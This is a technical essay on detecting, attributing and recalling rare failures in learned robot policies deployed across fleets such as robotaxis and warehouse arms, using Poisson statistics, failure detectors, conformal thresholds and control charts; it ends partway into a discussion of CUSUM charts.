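# Monitoring learned robot policies across large fleets with manufacturing reliability methods

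## Learned robot policies, fleets and rare failures

A learned robot policy is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Engineers create it by training a neural network on data instead of writing the rules themselves. Driverless taxis run such policies, as do some warehouse robots and humanoids. Because the maker copies one policy onto every machine, a flaw in it is present in thousands of robots at once, but it may appear so rarely that no single robot's history reveals it. Manufacturers have long dealt with a related problem, the defective part that occurs once in many thousand units. Over the twentieth century, they and their regulators developed control charts, warranty claim analysis and formal defect investigations to address it. Applying these methods to robots takes some care because software differs from a machined part in ways that affect the statistics.

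### From training data to the road

A neural network computes its output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are right on the training data. For robots that handle objects, the most compelling results so far have come from imitation, as Agia explains in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). People demonstrate a task many times, and the network learns to map camera and other sensor data to control targets, such as where the gripper should go next. Makers of driverless cars can add practice in simulation. Pony AI, a Chinese robotaxi company, says in a stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that pre-training builds basic driving skills and reinforcement learning then takes the policy beyond what human driving data contain. Reinforcement learning does this by strengthening the actions that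 turn out well in simulated traffic.

The same policy can act differently in two situations that look identical to a bystander. A camera almost never produces the same image twice, and a slight change of light can change how a network classifies an object. Some policies also choose partly at random by design. A diffusion policy, one common type, starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements, so it can produce different movements from the same image. Small differences then grow, because a robot that drifts off the path its demonstrators took sees things they seldom saw, acts a little worse there, and drifts further. Agia lists such compounding errors among the things that undermine learned policies in use, along with open-ended variability and the mismatch between training and deployment conditions. A single run therefore can't show whether a policy will always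 fail or always succeed in some kind of situation. An observer has to estimate its probability of failing in each kind.

Weights are data, and a maker can copy them exactly. Engineers package them with the rest of the software as a release, a dated version that goes out to some or all of the fleet. A release can reach vehicles quickly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the fix for a fault in 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began updating them on 16 June 2026, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. A later recall used the release to define which cars it covered, which were those with software older than an update of 17 September 2026, according to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

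That recall and another in the same month each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Pony AI counted 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide, another Chinese operator, had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, not necessarily all taxis, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). The published figure for Baidu's Apollo Go is distance rather than fleet size, with more than 390 million autonomous kilometres driven by 31 October, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

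Warehouses hold far more robots. Amazon announced its millionth in July 2025, but those robots span many models and run a good deal of conventional software. For monitoring purposes, a fleet is the set of robots in service that run versions of one maker's policy. Humanoid makers tend to announce how many units they have built or shipped, rather than how many are at work.

### Detection, attribution and recall

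Detection means noticing that some kind of failure is happening in a fleet more often than it should. Attribution means working out whether a release, a component, the training data or a road condition caused the failures. Recall means changing or withdrawing the policy and checking that the change worked. Manufacturers have decades of practice in all three.

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Western Electric, drew the first control chart in 1924. Every measurement in a factory varies a little, and inspectors need to know which variation to investigate. The chart plots a statistic, such as the share of faulty items in each day's sample, against limits based on the normal variation of the process. While the points stay inside the limits, the line keeps running. A point outside means that something has probably changed, perhaps a worn tool or a new batch of steel, and someone should check. Tighter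 limits catch real changes sooner but stop the line more often for random variation.

Warranty analysis uses repair claims to study failures in products that have already been sold. A car maker can't monitor every car it has sold, but owners bring failed ones back while repairs are free. Each claim records the car's age, the fault and, through the serial number, when the factory built it. Analysts group the claims by lot, a set of units made alike, such as one month's production, and compare lots at the same age. If cars built in March show three times as many pump failures by their sixth month as cars built in February, engineers can focus on what changed at the plant in March. The maker also uses the claims to forecast how many more to expect and how much money to set aside for them.

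Defect investigations address a different problem, which is that the maker holds most of the evidence and pays most of the cost of acting on it. Under a 1966 law, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate the safety of vehicles already on the road. It gathers complaints from owners and reports from makers, and demands further records where it sees a pattern. The law defines a defect as a flaw that creates an unreasonable risk, and a maker whose vehicles have one must notify owners and provide a remedy. A handful of similar, severe cases can be enough to start an investigation, even without a statistical signal.

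Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that established reliability methods still apply to AI if engineers reinterpret some terms. For instance, a software change counts as a repair, and evidence about one configuration may expire when that configuration changes.

### Events, exposure and the failure rate

An event is a recorded occurrence that meets a stated definition of failure, so the number of events depends on how the analyst words that definition. Exposure is the amount of use in which an event could have occurred, such as miles driven, parcels a robot arm tried to pick up, or encounters with school buses. The failure rate is events divided by exposure. Pan and colleagues point out that records of AI failures rarely include exposure, and that counts without it are not rates. If failures rise from ten last month to twenty this month, the policy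 may have got worse, or the fleet may have doubled.

Waymo publishes both its crash counts and its mileage. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, and its counts by crash type add up to 79 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. That is 0.29 crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 1.61 for human drivers on comparable streets. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault, so this rate measures involvement in crashes and is only a rough measure of policy failures.

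A failure rate should be measured per exposure to the situation in which the failure can occur. For example, a driving policy that mishandles stopped school buses would have fewer failures per mile if the company moved its cars to a district with fewer schools, even with the same software. Measuring failures per encounter with a stopped school bus would avoid this distortion.

### The Poisson count and the rule of three

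Even a policy with a perfectly steady failure rate produces uneven counts. Let the rate be λ events per unit of exposure, and let the fleet accumulate n units. Cut that exposure into a great many slices, each so thin that it has only a tiny chance of containing an event and practically none of containing two, and suppose that what happens in one slice has no bearing on the others. The number of events then follows the Poisson distribution:

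P(k events) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

The Poisson distribution has an average of λn and a standard deviation equal to the square root of λn. Waymo uses it for its confidence intervals. For 79 airbag crashes, the exact 95% interval runs from about 63 to 98, or from 0.23 to 0.36 per million miles, which is narrow enough to be useful. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo's published reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, implies that its cars had about three. The interval for three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so its upper limit is about 14 times its lower limit.

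The case of no events at all has a simple answer. With k = 0 the formula shrinks to e^(−λn), the chance of a clean record at rate λ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and λ ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a robot arm that has picked 60,000 parcels without dropping one has a 95% upper limit on its drop rate of 3/60,000, or one drop in 20,000 picks. At any higher rate, the arm would have had more than a 95% chance of dropping at least one parcel. The record gives little information about where the true rate lies below that limit, since an arm that never drops anything and an arm that drops one parcel in 30,000 could both have produced it. The rule also assumes a constant rate and independent events, and machines that share software can violate both assumptions.

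### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

The best-known use of this reasoning in robotics is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock that calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a death, then n miles without a death give a confidence of C = 1 − R^n that the cars are at least that reliable, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln R. At 95% confidence this is the rule of three, and dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

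That calculation was lenient because it assumed no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, then had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release, although in theory a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate matched the human one.

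Commercial service has since supplied the mileage. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) puts Waymo's total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March 2026. Three months later the total was 271.3 million, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in early July. The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference.

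Driving 275 million miles does not settle the question of deaths, because that figure assumes no fatalities and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result. By the same Poisson calculation, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. The national rate also includes freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers passenger vehicles on surface streets.

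A more awkward problem for monitoring is that those miles come from many different releases. Waymo pools them in most of its analysis because splitting them would reduce statistical power. By Waymo's count, its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week when the published total stood at 170 million. A release that ran on the whole fleet for four weeks at that pace would collect 16 million miles. If nobody died, the rule of three would give an upper limit on its death rate of about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

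### Why the fleet becomes the test

The same arithmetic limits what a maker can find before release. If a failure occurs once in 10 million miles on average, and the maker tests with Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars running around the clock, the cars cover 840,000 miles in two weeks. Their chance of encountering the failure at least once in that time is 1 − e^(−0.084), or 8%. A 95% chance would require 30 million miles, or more than sixteen months of driving. After release, the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so the failure occurs every two and a half weeks on average, and the chance of seeing it at least once in eight weeks is 96%.

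Makers rely heavily on simulation to make up for the shortage of miles. But a simulator can reproduce only the situations its builders enabled it to generate, and only as faithfully as they modelled them, so a policy may fail on a detail they left out. Waymo checks every candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operations, and uses the crash record from the road as validation after deployment. Failures still get through. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under active construction. According to the NHTSA filing, those and similar events in service led to the decision to recall the software. The fleet operating among the public will usually be the first sample large enough to contain even rarer failures. The maker can still influence how many times such a failure happens before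 somebody notices.

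## What counts as a failure, and how a fleet notices one

A large fleet of driverless taxis has a handful of failures a year if its maker counts only serious crashes, but thousands if it counts every hard stop, most of which are harmless. Failures can also be hard to detect. A crash leaves damage and witnesses, but a robot arm that puts a cup on the wrong shelf may leave no record unless a person or a program was monitoring it.

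### Five kinds of event

| Event | Severity | Frequency | Who decides that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | From a scratch to a death | Very low for serious crashes | The people involved, the police and the maker, from physical evidence |
| Traffic citation | Usually no harm | Low, and dependent on policing | A police officer |
| Human takeover | Unknown, because the takeover cuts the event short | High in early testing | The safety driver or operator |
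| Failed task | Usually lost time or a damaged object | Often high | Whoever checks the result against the task definition |
| Near miss | No harm, though sometimes only just | High, and dependent on the threshold | The analyst who sets the threshold |

Collisions give the most trustworthy counts because they leave physical evidence and often involve a second party with a reason to report them. But they are rare. At the rate in Waymo's published record, a crash with an airbag deployment happens about once every 3.4 million miles, so a release that drives 16 million miles before it is replaced would have about five. A release with twice the crash rate could have a similar count by chance.

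Citations are useful because they come from outside the company, but an officer has to notice the violation and have a legal way to cite a driverless car. A rise in citations may mean only that a city has started looking for violations.

Near misses are much more common. Analysts often define them by time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. A car 20 metres behind a stopped van and approaching at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Whether that counts as a near miss depends on the analyst's threshold. Near misses are attractive because they might serve as surrogates, meaning frequent events that stand in for rare, severe ones. The idea dates back to at least 1931, when the insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that workplaces have about 300 accidents without injury for every major one.

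Such a ratio need not hold for a particular flaw in a policy. Suppose a new release keeps a longer distance from the car ahead. Near misses will fall, but the car will drive between the cones of a construction zone as often as before. Those errors don't register as near misses, because the car comes close to nothing until it reaches the workers. A maker therefore has to check, for each kind of severe failure, that the surrogate rises when the failure does.

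For robot arms, the natural event to count is a failed task. Laboratories usually count a run as failed if the robot has not reached the goal within a time limit, so a slow robot and one that smashes a cup both count as one failure. Retries also make failure harder to define. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), a study of failure detectors, calls the choice of a single moment of failure fundamentally arbitrary when the robot may retry a step. A robot maker also has to decide whether five grasps at one bottle count as one attempt or five.

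### Why takeovers miss hazards

A takeover happens when a person supervising the robot stops it or takes control. For years California made companies that tested driverless cars report takeovers, which the state calls disengagements, and commentators ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. But the count depends on the supervisor as well as the policy, because a supervisor might not take over after failing to notice a cyclist, or might take over out of nervousness when the car would have coped.

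This can make progress look much faster than it is. Suppose a policy creates 100 hazards in a month and the supervisors notice 90. After an update it creates 80, but the supervisors, who have got used to a smoother ride, notice only half of them. Takeovers fall from 90 to 40, a drop of 56%, while hazards fall by only 20%. Unnoticed hazards rise from 10 to 40.

A takeover also prevents anyone from seeing how the event would have ended. Engineers can replay the moment in simulation, but the result depends on how they model the other road users. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a robot arm. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the detector had few failure frames to use. Only 9 to 14% of the frames from those attempts showed the failure,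 compared with 64 to 66% in one of the paper's simulations.

A fully driverless car has nobody on board to take over. It can request help from remote staff, but the request comes from the same software whose mistakes the maker is trying to find. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, nothing triggers a request.

### Matching exposure to the failure

The school calendar can distort a failure rate per mile, just as a move to a district with fewer schools would. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week. In term time, its cars meet 2,000 stopped school buses a week and illegally pass 20 of them, which is 5 failures per million miles, or 1 per 100 encounters. In the summer holidays, the cars drive the same distance but meet only 100 stopped buses a week and illegally pass one. The rate per mile has fallen by 95%, and a maker that sent out an update in June might well credit the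 update, even though the rate per encounter is still 1%.

Encounters are harder to count than miles because the count usually depends on the car's own perception. Suppose the cars meet 1,000 stopped buses. Their software fails to recognise 20, and the cars pass all 20. They also pass 5 of the 980 that the software recognised. The true failure rate is 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%, but the cars' logs contain only 5 failures in 980 encounters, or 0.5%. Unrecognised buses are missing from both counts, so worse perception leaves more failures out of the logs.

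An independent count avoids this. Some school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the extended stop arm, and a school district's timetable gives a rough idea of how many encounters to expect. The maker can also run recorded video through a larger network that would be too slow to run in the car, or have people label a random sample of the video.

If a robot arm drops transparent bottles but nothing else, its drops per attempt will change whenever the mix of goods changes, so the useful denominator is attempts on transparent bottles. Splitting attempts by category leaves fewer in each one, which makes each category's failure rate more uncertain.

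### Sentinel: comparing successive plans

No outside authority watches for failures by robots in warehouses and homes, so researchers have built failure detectors that run alongside the policy. A detector turns signals from each run into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Designers mostly want the alarm to stop the robot or call a person in time. Across a fleet, the maker could also count the alarms as suspected failures and plot the count on a control chart.

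*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector called Sentinel that compares a diffusion policy's successive plans where they overlap. At each decision the policy generates a sequence of, say, 16 movements. The robot carries out the first eight, and then the policy generates a new sequence. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. When the robot is doing well, successive plans tend to agree.

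Two plans may also differ for innocent reasons. A policy may have learned to pass an obstacle on either side, in which case one sample goes left and the next goes right. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of plans at each decision and measures the statistical distance between the two batches instead of comparing single plans. If D₁ is the distance between the first and second batches, D₂ the distance between the second and third, and so on, the score after j comparisons is

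η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

The detector raises an alarm when η exceeds a fixed limit. Because it adds up the distances, it can respond to slight jitter that persists through a run but would not show up in any single comparison.

Some failures involve no jitter. The robot stalls or puts an object in the wrong place while each plan agrees with the last. In simulated tests made up mostly of such failures, the consistency score caught only 44%. Sentinel's second component is a general-purpose vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. It receives a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and answers "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o, the model that Agia and colleagues used for most tasks, averaged 14 seconds per reply. That is acceptable when a robot has stalled, but too slow when it is about to knock something over.

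Sentinel raises an alarm if either component does. In the same simulations, the combination caught 93% of failures but increased the false-alarm rate by 7%. The video was essential. When GPT-4o received a single image instead, it classified every successful run in one simulated task as a failure.

### Reading the policy's internal features

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) detects failures using signals from inside the policy. It deals with vision-language-action models, large networks that convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models succeed on 80 to 90% of runs for tasks they were trained on but only 30 to 60% for new tasks, so a detector that needs retraining for each task is of limited use.

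The method has four steps:

1. Run the robot many times and label each whole run as a success or a failure.
2. At every step, record the vector of numbers in the network's final layer, just before the network converts it into a movement.
3. Train a small network of one or two layers to turn those vectors into a failure score. In the simpler version each step contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total.
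4. Set a threshold from the scores of successful runs.

This can carry over to new tasks because the internal vectors of failing runs tend to fall in the same region whatever the task. In one run plotted in the paper, the vectors entered that region after the robot dropped a pot. *SAFE* measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On simulated tasks the detector had not been trained on, its average was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

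Labelling whole runs takes little work but is crude, since a failed run may have gone well until its last few seconds. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train their detector to give failed runs a higher peak score than successful ones. They also treat the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure, and train the detector to score the moments after it higher than those before it. Its alarms came close to the moments that human annotators had marked, although they trained it without such marks. Engineers monitoring a fleet can use these time stamps to find the few seconds of video they need to look at.

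Both methods need failed runs to learn from. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns from successful runs only. It learns what the robot normally observes and gives unfamiliar observations a high score. This suits rare failures, of which a maker may have no examples yet. But a robot can succeed in unfamiliar conditions. When Agia and colleagues tested three detectors based on similarity to past observations, all three raised an alarm on every successful run in one set of altered scenes.

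### Conformal thresholds

Most of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a method that turns past scores into a limit with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, give a simple version. Take n successful runs that played no part in training, note the highest score in each, and sort those n scores from lowest to highest. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the score in position

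k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 successful runs and α = 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the first 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A new release or a new warehouse can break that condition, in which case the maker has to collect new successful runs and set the threshold again.

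By the same formula, guaranteeing a 5% false-alarm rate takes at least 19 runs, and guaranteeing a 1% rate takes at least 99. With fewer, k is larger than n, so no recorded score is high enough to serve as the threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold for their real robot at the 95th percentile of ten successful runs, but the lowest false-alarm rate that ten runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Even with enough runs, the guarantee holds only on average over the sets of runs that the maker might have collected. With 99 runs and a 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

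Successful runs can score high at certain moments, such as when the gripper closes. *SAFE*, Xu and colleagues, and Park and colleagues therefore vary the threshold during the run, setting it to the average score of successful runs at each moment plus a margin. Seligmann and colleagues keep it constant because a time-varying threshold is poorly suited to tasks whose duration can vary widely.

Either way, the guarantee covers only false alarms. Calibration uses successful runs, so a detector could satisfy the guarantee without ever catching a failure. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about detection would also need failed runs.

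### Tests on real robots

The evidence that these detectors catch failures outside simulation is thin. Sentinel's real-world test used a mobile robot pushing a chair, with ten successful runs and ten failures. The consistency score caught eight failures and raised one false alarm. GPT-4o caught nine and raised none. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. By the exact version of the rule of three, catching ten out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 74%. One false alarm in ten successful runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

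Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, ran a larger test, with 120 runs of a robot arm on six tasks. Half of the runs failed. Their detector uses the policy's internal features to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the pace of a typical successful run. They also retested earlier detectors on the same runs, measuring how well each separated moments before a failure from moments after it. On tasks left out of the detectors' training, their method had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a version of FAIL-Detect, 0.60 for *SAFE*'s simpler version, and 0.46 for Sentinel's consistency score, which is slightly worse than chance.

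Results for single tasks are based on about ten failures each and can vary widely. On pouring coffee beans, Bhardwaj and colleagues report 0.26 for their detector when its training included that task and 0.84 when it did not. Training on a task should not make the detector worse at it, so the difference probably reflects the small number of failures or an error in the table.

In a harder test, Huang and colleagues trained a detector in simulation, using only the disagreement between successive plans and the size of the commanded movements, and then used it on a humanoid robot without further training. They counted a judgement as correct if the detector raised an alarm on a failure or stayed silent on a success. Over 24 attempts to pick up a pear or a milk carton, their detector was right 11 times, compared with an average of 12 for a coin toss. *SAFE*'s simpler version was right 5 times,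 and a single-sample form of Sentinel's score was right once.

Ahmed and colleagues also had mixed results with a detector that tracks internal features matched to nameable concepts, such as "gripper near bowl". Their best version caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first. On the real robot, the uncertainty intervals for their main detectors included chance performance.

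New detectors tend to outperform the alternatives in the papers that introduce them, then do worse when other laboratories test them. This may be partly because the robots and policies differ, since a detector tuned to one policy's behavior won't necessarily suit another's. So a maker has to measure a detector's catch rate on its own robots and failures rather than rely on a published figure.

Seligmann and colleagues combine an internal-feature score with a check on successive plans. They warn that the combination can miss failures in which both look normal, such as when a robot ignores its instruction and smoothly does something else. This gap matters especially for a fleet because, if every robot runs the same policy, the mistake can recur across the fleet without setting off any of the detectors.

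### The base-rate problem

These studies also test detectors on runs where failure is common. In the three real-world tasks in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), the policy succeeded only 50 to 75% of the time. A commercial fleet should fail far less often, so a larger share of alarms would be false even if the detector were just as accurate.

Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 attempts, of which 100 fail. Its detector catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of successes. It therefore raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900 successes), so about 8% of its alarms are real. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of successes and failures, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

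Now suppose a new release doubles the failures to 200. True alarms double to 180 and false alarms are 998, so the total rises by only 8%, from 1,089 to 1,178. Chance alone would make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 33, so a rise of 89 is still noticeable if nothing else changes. But a false-alarm rate of 1.09% instead of 1% would produce the same rise with no additional failures, and a change of season or new packaging might be enough to cause that.

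An error rate of 1% is also optimistic. In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues' detector caught 64% of failures by the end of a run, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%. At those rates, doubling the invented fleet's failures would raise its alarms from 5,059 to 5,118, an increase smaller than one standard deviation of the total.

### From alarms to a usable count

The most direct solution is to have people review the alarms. At two minutes each, all 1,089 take about 36 hours. The review replaces the misleading alarm total with a count of confirmed failures, which rises from 90 to 180 when the failure rate doubles. If reviewers only have time for 200 randomly chosen alarms, they should find about 17 real failures before the change and 31 after it. Scaling these counts up to all the alarms gives the right totals on average, but with more uncertainty than a full review. The reviewers need a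 fixed definition of failure, and it helps if they don't know which release produced each video.

Reviewing alarms can't reveal the failures the detector missed. The example has ten among 98,911 silent runs, and a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no failures would still be consistent with almost 300 missed failures. Reviewers can improve their odds by sampling more heavily from runs that scored just below the threshold, and giving those runs less weight in the estimate to compensate. This helps little with failures that scored low, which the maker has to find through customer complaints, damaged goods or other records that don't depend on the detector.

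A second detector can do part of the reviewers' work. If it examines only the first detector's alarms, confirms 95% of the real failures and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, about 86 true and 50 false alarms remain. Well over half of the remaining alarms are then real, and if failures doubled, the total would rise from about 135 to 221. The second detector can be slow because it handles only about 1% of the runs. A vision-language model that takes 14 seconds per alarm would check all 1,089 in a little over four hours.

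Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its detectors does, and Liu and colleagues and Seligmann and colleagues use the same rule. This makes sense for stopping a robot, where missing a failure is worse than a false alarm. For counting failures across a fleet, it is usually better to require both detectors to agree. Requiring agreement helps less if both detectors make errors for the same reason, such as glare on a shared camera.

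The remaining reply is arithmetic. If a detector catches a share s of failures and raises false alarms on a share f of successes, and a share a of all runs produce alarms, then the estimated failure rate is

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests. Before the change, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 100 failures in 100,000 attempts, and after it, 200. Even if s and f are exactly right, chance variation in the number of alarms makes the first estimate uncertain by about 70 failures either way.

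The weakness of this estimate is that f, the false-alarm rate, is seldom known precisely enough. If the maker believes that f is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the estimate becomes 212 failures instead of 100. If the maker believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point requires checking about 38,000 successful runs. Reviewing all 1,089 alarms is far less work, and it doesn't depend on f, which the next release may change.

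## Control charts for rare events

Once a maker has a weekly count of confirmed events, it has to decide whether a high count is worth investigating. In *Quality Control Charts*, an early article, Shewhart wrote that temperature, humidity, wear and the workers' state of mind may cause variation that a manufacturer can't control. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) called such influences chance causes and contrasted them with assignable causes, which an engineer can find and remove. A maker wastes time if it looks for the reason behind a chance fluctuation or waits for an assignable cause to go away by itself.

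In a fleet, the chance causes include traffic, weather and pedestrians stepping into the road. An assignable cause might be a new release, a batch of misaligned cameras or a move into a city whose lane markings were missing from the training data.

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and its policy makes one confirmed error per million miles. The maker expects four errors a week and wants to know quickly if the rate doubles to eight.

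### Three-sigma limits on small counts

Shewhart's chart has limits three standard deviations (three sigma) on either side of the average. A weekly Poisson count with an average of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, so the limits are −2 and 10, and the chart signals at 11 events or more. If the rate is steady, that happens in 0.28% of weeks, so the average run length, the average time until the chart signals, is about 350 weeks. If the rate doubles, 18% of weeks have 11 events or more, and the average run length falls to 5.4 weeks.

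That is tolerable, although the chart can never signal an improvement because its lower limit is −2. The chart works less well if the maker plots each day separately to detect changes sooner. The expected count is then 0.57, and 56% of days have no events. The upper limit is 2.84, so three events in a day cause a signal, which happens by chance about once every seven weeks. With hourly counts, the upper limit drops to 0.49. Every event then causes a signal, so a fleet with nothing wrong produces about four false alarms a week. A single event is enough to cause a signal whenever the expected count per period is below about 0.09.

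Factories met this problem when their defect rates fell to a few parts per million. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* says the results include meaningless control limits, extra false alarms and missed improvements. Hospitals have the same problem. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a chapter on statistical process control, uses a record of 2,193 births in which 16 babies showed signs of oxygen shortage. More than half of the two-week periods had no cases, so the median count was zero. This disables another common test, which looks for long runs of points on one side of the median. Counting over months or quarters would make the chart usable but delay every signal.

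### Charts of the gap between events

An alternative is to plot the gaps between events. A g chart plots the number of opportunities from one event to the next, such as births, parcels or miles. If each opportunity carries the same small risk, the gaps follow a geometric distribution, and the three-sigma limits are

x̄ ± 3√(x̄(x̄ + 1))

where x̄ is the average gap. For the fleet, x̄ is 1 million miles and the upper limit is about 4 million, which is a week of driving without an event. The lower limit is again below zero. Because the geometric distribution has a long right tail, 1.8% of gaps exceed the upper limit even at a steady rate, and the chart falsely signals an improvement about every 14 weeks.

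A t chart plots the time between events instead. For Poisson events, these times follow the exponential distribution, which is also lopsided. Raising each time to the power 1/3.6 makes the distribution nearly symmetric, so the analyst can set ordinary three-sigma limits on the transformed values and convert them back. For the fleet's average gap of 42 hours, the upper limit is almost 13 days and the lower limit is about nine seconds. Two weeks without an event would signal an improvement, but the chart would signal a deterioration only if two events happened within about nine seconds of each other. Even if the rate doubled to eight events a week, that would happen only about once in 20 years.

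*SPC Charts for Rare Events* recommends using a gap chart mainly to spot improvement, alongside an ordinary chart to spot deterioration. One short gap between failures is weak evidence that a policy has got worse, because short gaps are common whatever the failure rate. To catch deterioration early, a chart has to combine evidence from several gaps or several weeks.

### Deriving the Poisson CUSUM

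The statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence in 1954, and the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, has been a standard chart ever since. Its ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a week's count would be if the rate had doubled than if it had not. For a count of x, the Poisson formula gives

P(x at rate 8) / P(x at rate 4) = (e⁻⁸ 8ˣ / x!) / (e⁻⁴ 4ˣ / x!) = 2ˣ e⁻⁴

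Multiplying the ratios for successive weeks gives the evidence from all of them together, provided the weeks are independent. It is easier to add logarithms. Taking the logarithm to base 2 turns the ratio into

x − 4/ln 2 = x − 5.77

Each event adds 1 to the score and each week subtracts 5.77. A week with six events is slight evidence of a doubling, and a week with five is slight evidence against it. For a change from any rate λ₀ to another rate λ₁, the score is still proportional to the count minus an allowance of (λ₁ − λ₀)/ln(λ₁/λ₀).

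A plain running total would have a flaw. After a good year it would be far below zero, and a new fault would have to cancel all that credit before the total became positive. Page's chart therefore never goes below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 5.77)

This is equivalent to finding, each week, the starting point for the change that best fits the recent counts. The maker signals when S reaches 10, at which point the counts since S was last zero are 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as probable under the doubled rate as under the original rate.

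In the invented record below, a faulty release goes out at the start of week 5.

| Week | Events | Score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +1.23 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.77 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | +3.23 | 3.23 |
| 6 | 7 | +1.23 | 4.46 |
| 7 | 10 | +4.23 | 8.69 |
| 8 | 6 | +0.23 | 8.92 |
| 9 | 9 | +3.23 | 12.15 (signal) |

No week has more than ten events, so the three-sigma chart would never have signaled. The last zero, in week 4, gives a rough estimate of when the change began.

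### False alarms and delay

With a limit of 10, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,024 weeks. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the general result that a limit of b on the natural-logarithm scale guarantees an average run length of at least eᵇ.

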